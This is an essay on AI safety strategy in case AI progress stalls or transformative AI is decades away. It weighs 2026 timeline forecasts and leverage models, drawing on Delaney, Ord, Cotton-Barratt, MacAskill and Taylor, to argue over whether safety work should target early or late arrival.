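# AI safety strategy if progress stalls or transformative AI is decades away

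## What a stall or a long wait means, and where forecasts stand

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. People in the field worry that these systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that criminals or governments will use them for attacks or repression. Some work at the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, in government or at nonprofits funded largely by philanthropic grants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the outside organizations that test what models can do: METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, RAND and two government bodies, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

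Nearly every AI safety plan depends on when transformative AI will arrive. Testing one model takes weeks, and the results are out of date within a year. Training a researcher takes about five years, and negotiating a treaty can take ten. If AI able to do all of a laboratory's research arrives in 2027, only the quickest of this work will finish in time. If it arrives in 2060, much of what people learn from today's models may no longer apply, and much will depend on whether the field has kept its money, staff and reputation for thirty years.

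Transformative AI means AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Most predictions are about AGI, which could arrive before transformative AI because a capable system still has to spread through firms and public services before it changes much. In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when one or the other will arrive. People tend to quote only the median, but a forecast with a median of 2030 can still include a one-in-five chance of no arrival before 2060.

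### Four situations that look alike

A stall is a period of years in which the best AI systems improve much more slowly than before, whatever the cause. A technical stall is one caused by the technology itself. Today's paradigm, or basic way of building AI, is to pretrain large neural networks on human data and then train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed. Much of the progress within that paradigm has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money. If scaling stopped producing gains and nobody had a new paradigm ready, each year's best models would be much like the previous year's.

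Governments or companies can also slow AI on purpose. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A deliberate slowdown and a technical stall might look the same on a chart of model abilities, but they have nearly opposite effects on safety work. Officials who order a pause have accepted that the danger is real and will probably fund research during the pause, whereas officials who see the technology fail to improve are more likely to conclude that there was never any danger.

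A market crash is a sharp fall in the value of AI companies and in investment in them, and it can happen with or without a stall. A small example of a fall without a stall came in the first week of November 2026, when Digital Journal reported a "bloodbath" among technology firms as the US midterm elections fed fears about AI. That same week, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. An AI winter goes deeper than a crash, because disappointed expectations cause both funding for AI and belief in it to collapse. In a crash, investors can abandon an industry whose product people still think is important, as they did with internet companies in 2000.

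AI may also improve every year without stalling and still take decades to transform society, as electricity did. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out this view with some sympathy: AI may speed up its own development less than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds) may prove patchier and weaker, and society may change more gradually. He adds that the strongest sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction. A safety researcher who accepts these arguments still has the same problem to solve, with more time but quite possibly a smaller audience, because each year's warning of imminent AGI will have turned out wrong.

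### How forecasts shortened in November 2026

The evidence from 2026 does not suggest that a stall has begun. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

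The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

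METR also guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Outsiders can inspect the benchmark trend but mostly cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for that attribution. Any forecast of runaway progress depends on it.

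In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more research labour a doubled pace of progress would require. Model capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, she estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output varies with the square root of each, a speed-up of *s* from labour alone needs *s*² times as much labour, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own gain at about twelve times.

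Because ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress. In a July 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how far their work can be divided and recombined. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a shorter horizon than Trammell's.

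On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its timelines, citing METR's assessment as the largest single reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone imposes a substantial slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% probability that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

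The change was sudden. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group then used METR's figures to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. (Adding four-fifths of the extra 0.9 on Anthropic's index to 1 gives about 1.7.) The most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

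To turn the 1.7 into a date, Lifland and colleagues discarded every run of their model that did not match it. The median arrival date in the remaining runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Two of these do not use METR's estimate but still rely on reports from people inside the industry, one on self-reported productivity gains and the other on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI performs. The group published in haste, warned of possible modelling errors and could not determine why its earlier model had been wrong. The forecast moved this far largely because of one document, so it could move back if that document does not hold up, though the several methods agree on the general direction.

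Others shortened their timelines in the same weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. He also devotes a section to the many remaining sceptics.

### Forecasts that still run past mid-century

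The newest large forecast with a long tail predates all this by six months. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with proven records of prediction). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026, which used a demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

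The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians together gives a crude estimate of the overall chances, about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which leaves 40% for a wait of some four decades or more.

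It is unclear how far to trust these numbers. The panel's median expert also expected that, by the end of 2026, the best model would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and Williams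 notes that the proof has since passed independent verification.

Forecasters were more accurate about AI's economic effects. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared. This is some evidence for a long timeline to transformative AI, but weaker evidence for a long timeline to AGI.

Definitions account for part of the spread. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey. Central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. Even so, the 2026 panel's central forecast is surprisingly similar to expert opinion a decade ago, when Müller and Bostrom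 (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the match may be partly coincidence.

### Why a small chance of a long wait needs a plan

Suppose a funder gives the AI Futures Project's view a weight of four-fifths and the expert panel's one-fifth, and that the AI Futures view gives no chance of AGI arriving after 2050. The panel's 60% for a later date then becomes 12% overall, or 20% if the panel's weight is one-third. A person can therefore find the November forecasts largely convincing and still put the chance of a long wait at 10 or 20%.

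Planners in other fields routinely prepare for chances of this size. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a conflict over Taiwan, which calls for comprehensive planning even from people who think it unlikely. How much effort the long wait deserves also depends on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time. At a probability of 15%, an hour spent on the long wait matches an hour spent on early arrival only if its leverage is nearly six times as great (0.85 divided by 0.15). That ratio would be hard to reach if half the field moved, but it may be easy to reach for the first few people working on a neglected question.

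Most research planning can start once it is apparent that transformative AI is a long way off, because there will still be time for it. This is less true of anything that people must settle beforehand, such as whether an institute has reserves when its donors lose interest, or whether a law depends on a forecast that has just failed. Reputation is a harder case, because people who warn of transformative AI in 2027 are choosing their words now. If it does not arrive then, their warning will be a false alarm, even if it was reasonable when they gave it.

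There are five competing positions on what to do. Some people would work as if AI will arrive soon, arguing that effort counts most when time is short. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes spreading effort across early and late arrival, because he thinks AI could arrive at any of a wide range of dates. Some researchers would put more into basic research that stays useful whatever paradigm comes next. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect gradual adoption over decades and would rely mainly on the kinds of institutions that handled earlier inventions. Some campaigners see a market crash as a chance to win restrictions while the industry is weak.

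These camps disagree about what could stall progress and whether a stall would leave enough chips, models and skilled people for a quick restart. They also disagree about how much the record of failed AGI predictions should count against present ones, and whether false alarms destroy trust. The effect of past AI winters on researchers and their funding is evidence of how much of the safety field would survive another. Its survival also depends on which present funders, institutes and laws could outlast a loss of interest. Planetary defence (the effort to protect the Earth from asteroids) and climate science have decades of experience with this problem.

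## The case for working as if AI will arrive soon

Some people who want the field to work as if AI will arrive soon think it is more likely to arrive late. They claim that an hour of safety work does far more good if AI arrives within a few years than if it arrives in 2050, and that this difference can outweigh the lower probability of early arrival.

The claim is easiest to check as a formula. The value of an effort is its leverage at each possible date, multiplied by the probability of that date and added up:

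value of an effort = Σ p(t) × L(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in period t, and L(t) is the leverage of the effort if it does. How leverage changes with arrival time depends on the project. A quick test of a current model helps mainly if AI arrives early, while a doctoral scholarship helps mainly if it arrives late.

### How an unlikely early date can win

*Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, works through an example. It uses the dates of the decisions that will matter most for AI instead of arrival dates, because some of these decisions will come before AI arrives and others after. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supplied the first column of figures below, and the leverage figures are the post author's rough guesses.

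| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The years before 2029 rank first despite having the smallest share of the important decisions. This result depends heavily on their leverage multiplier of 3. If that multiplier were below about 1.7, 2029–2032 would rank first, and if leverage were the same in every period, the years after 2036 would rank first with 40%. The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and the author says they are quite possibly "totally wrong".

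The post applies the figures to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make this person 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. If AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, studying and working would be equally good, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the rate. Under Greenblatt's spread of arrival dates, the degree is the better choice. It becomes the worse choice when the calculation includes leverage, because the student would miss the two years in which an extra person counts most.

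Even on these figures, 56% of the weight is on 2029 or later, and leverage falls as more people join, so the table does not justify moving everyone into early work.

### Why leverage might be higher early

The main argument for giving much more weight to scenarios where transformative AI arrives early is that fewer people would be working on safety in them. If it arrives in 2028, only people who already understand the problem will be able to help, whereas by 2045 governments and philanthropists will have had two decades to take an interest.

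Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, even to within a factor of a hundred, so he assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one more hour of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that everyone will do before the solution is needed. An hour is worth ten times as much if that total is a tenth as large.

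He then compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late, and that late arrival would receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was less likely.

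The calculation favors effort aimed at late arrival if that scenario receives less than about three times the resources of early arrival, and one colleague put the ratio at only 1.4. A stall could lower it. Suppose, ignoring work already done, that the field has either three years at its present size or thirty years at half that size. The longer period yields five times as much work, so the calculation still favors early effort. If the field shrinks to a fifth of its size for those thirty years, the ratio drops to two and late effort is favored. The neglect argument therefore holds in a mild AI winter but not a severe one, because it depends on the field having plenty of people and money if AI arrives late.

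Some funders make the same assumption. The grantmaking platform Manifund argues in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that large donors should give away 30 to 50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The philosopher Will MacAskill had suggested about 5%, with the rest invested for later. Manifund expects donations to grow faster than anything a present donor could earn by waiting, because future donors who take AI seriously already own AI investments. If AI shares crash, though, less money will be donated in later years, and a donor would have done better to keep some money in safer assets.

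In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney gives four reasons to favour early dates, including neglect and predictability. If AI arrives soon, it will probably come from companies that people can already name, using roughly today's methods, under political leaders now in office. A researcher preparing for 2045 has to guess at all of this, and there may be an AI winter and a change of paradigm before then.

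Another reason, which Delaney calls firefighting, is that early arrival may be more dangerous. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes six percentage points to the total risk, and late arrival contributes four. Effort also tends to change the risk most when the outcome is most uncertain. In a standard logistic model, a little extra work changes a risk of q in proportion to q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for the early case and about 0.05 for the late one. The same work therefore changes the risk more than four times as much in the early case, which slightly outweighs late arrival being four times as likely.

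By the same reasoning, the most pessimistic people in the field should concentrate on late arrival. Someone who puts the risk at 95% for early arrival and 50% for late arrival should expect effort to achieve about five times as much in the late case, because early arrival is nearly hopeless. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after the card player who assumes that the one card that can save the hand is still to come. The danger of early arrival is therefore a good reason to concentrate on it only for people who think the danger is moderate.

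His last reason is option value. Someone who prepares for early arrival and is wrong still has time to make a new plan, but there is no such time for someone who prepares for 2045 if AI arrives in 2028.

He weighs these against several advantages of later dates. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some work has to happen in a fixed order, and a later US administration may be more open to regulation. A slower transition might also produce a better future, although it gives autocracies, especially China, more time to take the lead. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses several of these points to argue for later dates, but it too finds that experienced people who can start work immediately probably have the most leverage if AI arrives early.

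Delaney thinks the case for planning around early arrival is somewhat stronger, and suggests that people plan for roughly the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. People who follow this rule can still make very different plans, because the date depends on the forecast they use. It falls around 2027 on the AI Futures Project's November forecast and in the mid-2040s on the expert panel's figures.

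### Why an organisation might pick one date

The formula sums over every possible date. A large funder can try to prepare for many of them by supporting some projects that suit AI arriving in 2028 and others that suit 2045. A policy institute with twelve staff is much less able to divide its efforts, since it must decide whom to hire and which officials to get to know, and a plan meant to suit every date moderately well may not work for any of them. It may do better to choose a year by which it wants to have solved its part of the problem and plan backward from there.

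The arrival year that planners assume affects which risks are sensible. Suppose the field badly needs a new organisation and the only available founders are good but not ideal. If AI is fifteen years away, a funder can wait two years for better founders. If it is four years away, waiting uses up half the remaining time, so the funder should probably back the founders who are available.

This argument applies to single organisations, and it gives a funder no reason to back only those that plan for early arrival. People can also divide the work by timeline. Even if they all gave the same probabilities, Delaney would have staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts focus on very early arrival, and secondary school pupils on later dates.

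### What happens if progress stalls anyway

People who expect progress to slow after 2030 can still favor working as if AI will arrive soon. Companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on training runs for many more years, so each year of rapid scaling may carry a higher chance of AGI than any year after scaling slows. On this view, the field should put most of its effort into the years of rapid scaling, and make a new plan if 2030 passes without AGI and progress slows.

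Delaney's sorting of projects suggests that the new plan would move people out of work on AI companies' internal policies, which is useful mainly if AI arrives very soon. They would instead build careers, recruit newcomers, and work on policy in China and in middle powers (influential countries outside the two AI superpowers). People working on US government policy could largely carry on, because that work matters for nearly every arrival date.

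All this assumes that people and organisations can change direction when they need to. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has shifted towards working as if AI will arrive soon. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the charity would put its new effort into AGI and produce very little on other causes. The change was smaller than it looked, because the charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI.

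Turning back may be harder. 80,000 Hours described the change as a bet, set a fairly high threshold for abandoning it, and said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. A commenter on the announcement, untanglerfish, asked for a firmer public commitment to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Without such a trigger, staff whose jobs depend on the strategy will decide whether it has failed.

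A good trigger for changing strategy is hard to write because forecasts have swung so quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* says that OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular in early 2025, and that expectations lengthened again later that year. After January 2026 the charity changed "AGI by 2030" in its strategy to "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. By then opinion was already reversing. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says that he recorded a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, and that another large shift was well under way before he published it. An organisation that changed strategy with each swing would have done so twice in about a year. 80,000 Hours changed its wording but kept its strategy,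 which looks wise in hindsight. However, an organisation that has learned to ignore false signs of a slowdown may also be slow to recognise a real one.

Studies of scientists who change subject give some idea of how hard it is to redirect research. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists' work tends to have less impact the further they move from what they did before. This pattern appears across fields and career stages, and it held during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many scientists changed direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists to new topics. Even a small change of direction required substantial funding, although the scientists who pursued the targeted grants may have been productive enough to make up for the expense.

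Young people who change discipline also tend to do worse. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants to doctoral programmes at one US university. The average applicant who changed discipline was 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, against a baseline of 15%. Those who enrolled completed their degrees at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time, and there was no reliable sign that better publications made up for it. Some of this may reflect the kind of person who changes discipline rather than the change itself.

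Most redirection within AI safety would be a smaller change than switching disciplines. A researcher who tests this year's models for deception could move to a ten-year study of deception and keep most of the same skills. Someone whose expertise is in one company's procedures, or in a paradigm that has just run out, would have to make a bigger change. Myers's finding is the more worrying one for a stall, because it suggests that redirection takes money, and a stall may come just as donors are leaving. Researchers will have the time that Delaney counts on for making a new plan, but there may be no money to pay them.

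### Work that cannot start late

Delaney makes one exception to his point about option value for some long-term work, such as building a community, which takes years of steady effort and can't be rushed at the end. Toby Ord's earlier essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* argues more generally that improving one's own abilities and increasing the labour available later are worth most when done early, because every later year benefits.

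Delay does more harm when a community is growing. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good and supplies much of AI safety's staff and money, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At 15%, a community doubles in five years, so starting five years late leaves it half as large for as long as the growth continues. Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which extra work now raises all future work by the same percentage. The value of a contribution then depends on how much work people have already done and no longer on how much they will do. With his colleagues' median guesses, the figure of 3.3 in favour of early arrival fell to 0.66, which makes effort aimed at late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as effort aimed at early arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

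Defenders of the position can reply that work on early arrival also builds the field. A team that spends 2027 testing models trains people who will still be in the field in 2035, as Forethought accepts. The field's growth also levels off eventually, and after that a five-year delay in starting makes little difference. If AI arrives in 2060, a community that began to expand in 2031 instead of 2026 will probably have caught up.

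The reply is weaker if AI arrives in the mid-2030s. Suppose the field prepares only for early arrival, recognises its mistake in 2031, and AI arrives in 2036. A ten-year treaty negotiation begun in 2031 would be half finished, and the first newly trained researchers would just be starting work. In the Coefficient Giving example, a fifth of the important decisions fall between 2033 and 2036, more than fall before 2029.

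Ord's essay also lists making an organisation less likely to collapse as one of the improvements best made soon. This is a reason for an institute to build its financial reserves now, whatever AI arrival date it is planning for.

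## The case for spreading effort across early and late arrival

Financial reserves are useful whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, but most projects suit some dates much better than others. Toby Ord thinks the field as a whole should cover the full range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, he argues that planners should plan for both short and long timelines instead of trying to decide between them, because nobody has the evidence to settle the question.

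### Why lasting disagreement supports a wide forecast

Well-informed people have argued about AI timelines for years and still disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast must believe that equally capable people who disagree are very likely wrong. But in a dispute between equals, each side should expect to be wrong about half the time.

People on each side also have wide forecasts. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided this forecast by US presidential terms: 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On this forecast, a plan that suited only the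 most likely term would have about a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He defines it partly as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong. He chose that threshold because safety work has to take effect before it is reached. In the comments under *Broad Timelines*, one reader objected that such milestones are vague and could arrive years apart. Ord replied that with a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, forecasters would argue about the last 1% and still not know when the deadline falls.

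The argument from disagreement works best if the people who disagree are equally reliable. Todd found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to give later dates less weight. Doing so would make Ord's median earlier, but his forecast would still span a wide range of dates, since even Kokotajlo's extended past 2050.

Planners who are unsure when transformative AI will arrive should prepare for both early and late arrival rather than pick whichever date they like. Ord gives an example in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Suppose some experts expect a volcano to erupt within a year and others think it will take ten years or more. The town below needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they will be useless if the volcano erupts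 within a year.

### How a late arrival would differ

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the leading companies and methods will be much the same as now. By 2035 a great deal could have changed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Over the next nine years, a bursting bubble may ruin today's leading companies. American limits on chip exports may push China to build a better chip industry of its own, and China may invade Taiwan. High unemployment may make strict regulation popular. The safety field may also have lost much of its influence because the changes it warned of will not have happened.

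Ord concludes that people should take more interest in proposals that have no chance today and less in projects built around particular companies or officials. They should also be slower to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now, and more careful about naming a year that could pass without incident. Some large projects make sense only if there is time for them. He says in the interview that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

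### Which slow projects are worth starting

Ord lists work that can pay off well but usually takes years:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a movement
- foundational research
- writing a book
- a doctorate or a major change of career
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training students in AI safety or governance

Some of these projects grow for a long time after they start. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

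Ord uses writing a book as an example. He allows about five years to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for it to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at about one in five. If the book is worthless when it comes too late and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with unlimited time. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

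A loss of 20% is easy to make up, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. But Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The table below compares a five-year project with quick work that helps whenever AI arrives. The last column assumes quick work does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years, the multiplier Coefficient Giving's example used for the years before 2029.

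| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the slow project keeps | How much better it must be than quick work | The same, with triple leverage for early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 67% | 33% | 3 times | 7 times |

In the first row, quick work is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4, and the slow project has to match that with 80% of its value. So on Ord's forecast, a slow project needs only a modest advantage over quick work. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

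The book is a favourable example because most of a book's effect comes within a few years of publication. A movement that grows for two decades does most of its good near the end, so it would lose more of its impact if AI arrived in the middle. In the July interview, Ord put the loss for a five-year project at 20% or even 50%, but said that a project with ten or a hundred times the impact would easily outweigh it.

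One commenter on the essay agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates but still thought most people should work on early arrival. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and thought that work aimed at early arrival carries over to late arrival better than the reverse. That may be true of skills and research teams, but work such as testing models does little to produce treaties or government careers.

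How much the field should change also depends on what it is doing now. Ord suspects that AI safety has gone beyond insuring against early arrival and is betting on it, though he says he doesn't know the full range of work under way. By contrast, another commenter said that much research on matters other than alignment rests on an unstated assumption that there will be decades to use the results.

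Like Delaney, Ord thinks different people should prepare for different arrival dates, instead of everyone preparing for all of them. In his view, those with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over ten years should take it. He thinks governments, unlike the safety field, still give far too little attention to early arrival.

### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

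So far the argument has treated the good a project does as a single quantity. In their January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Mia Taylor divide it in two. Some work lowers the chance that AI takes control from humanity. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Other work improves the future if AI does not take over, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI does not take over.

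MacAskill and Taylor consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely achieve it, AI capabilities will probably rise very fast, and there will be no binding international agreement. The safety field will be rich from its AI investments but will have little time to spend the money. If it happens by 2035, perhaps after a brief AI winter, China has a substantial chance of leading, and governments and firms will have had a decade to get used to AI at roughly its present level. If it happens by 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation will probably be slower, so people may have time to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on safety. The safety field will know more by then, but it may have little influence over a project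 run by a government or based in China.

To compare how good the future would be in each case, Taylor and MacAskill both estimated the chance of a nearly ideal one. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on no takeover and on the earlier items in the list going well. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
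| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects and bargains well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Total given in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's reasoning shows why the middle date gives the best chance of avoiding this. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. She gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gains one. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. For 2045, she lowers the coup risk to 7% but raises China's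 chance of a decisive lead to 50%.

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With this correction, her figures give 2035 an advantage over 2045 of about 75% rather than 93%, and 2035 still ranks first.

The totals imply that someone trying to prevent a takeover should concentrate on the 2027 case if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 case, on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. The authors think that experienced people who can start immediately probably meet that threshold, but that funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, funders can build organisations and may eventually be able to hire AI researchers in almost unlimited numbers. The note therefore suggests that funders plan for something closer to 2035.

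People who want to improve how the future goes if AI doesn't take over should focus on even later arrival dates for transformative AI, around 2045. The authors expect a takeover to be less likely by then, because society will have had longer to prepare and AI will probably improve more gradually, although today's methods may turn out to be safer than later ones. Planning for later dates favours recruiting students, supporting candidates for junior political office and helping an AI safety field grow in China.

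These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. If a funder could reduce the risk equally in both cases, MacAskill's 54% advantage for 2035 would disappear once the funder thought 2027 was about one and a half times as likely as 2035.

The authors have little confidence in the numbers. They at first expected the latest date to come out best, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. The table supports their doubts. The first two rows give 2035 an advantage over 2027 of only 4 to 6%, and nearly all the rest comes from the rows on values and reflection, where Taylor calls her own figures "illegible guesses".

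The authors also differ four- or fivefold on how good a future without a takeover would be, mainly because MacAskill sets a stricter standard for good values. This hardly affects which arrival dates to focus on, because each author's optimism or pessimism applies to all of them. It matters more for which kinds of work to do. If avoiding a takeover secures only 7% of the future's potential value, there is a great deal to gain from making a future without a takeover better.

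### Being ready at any time

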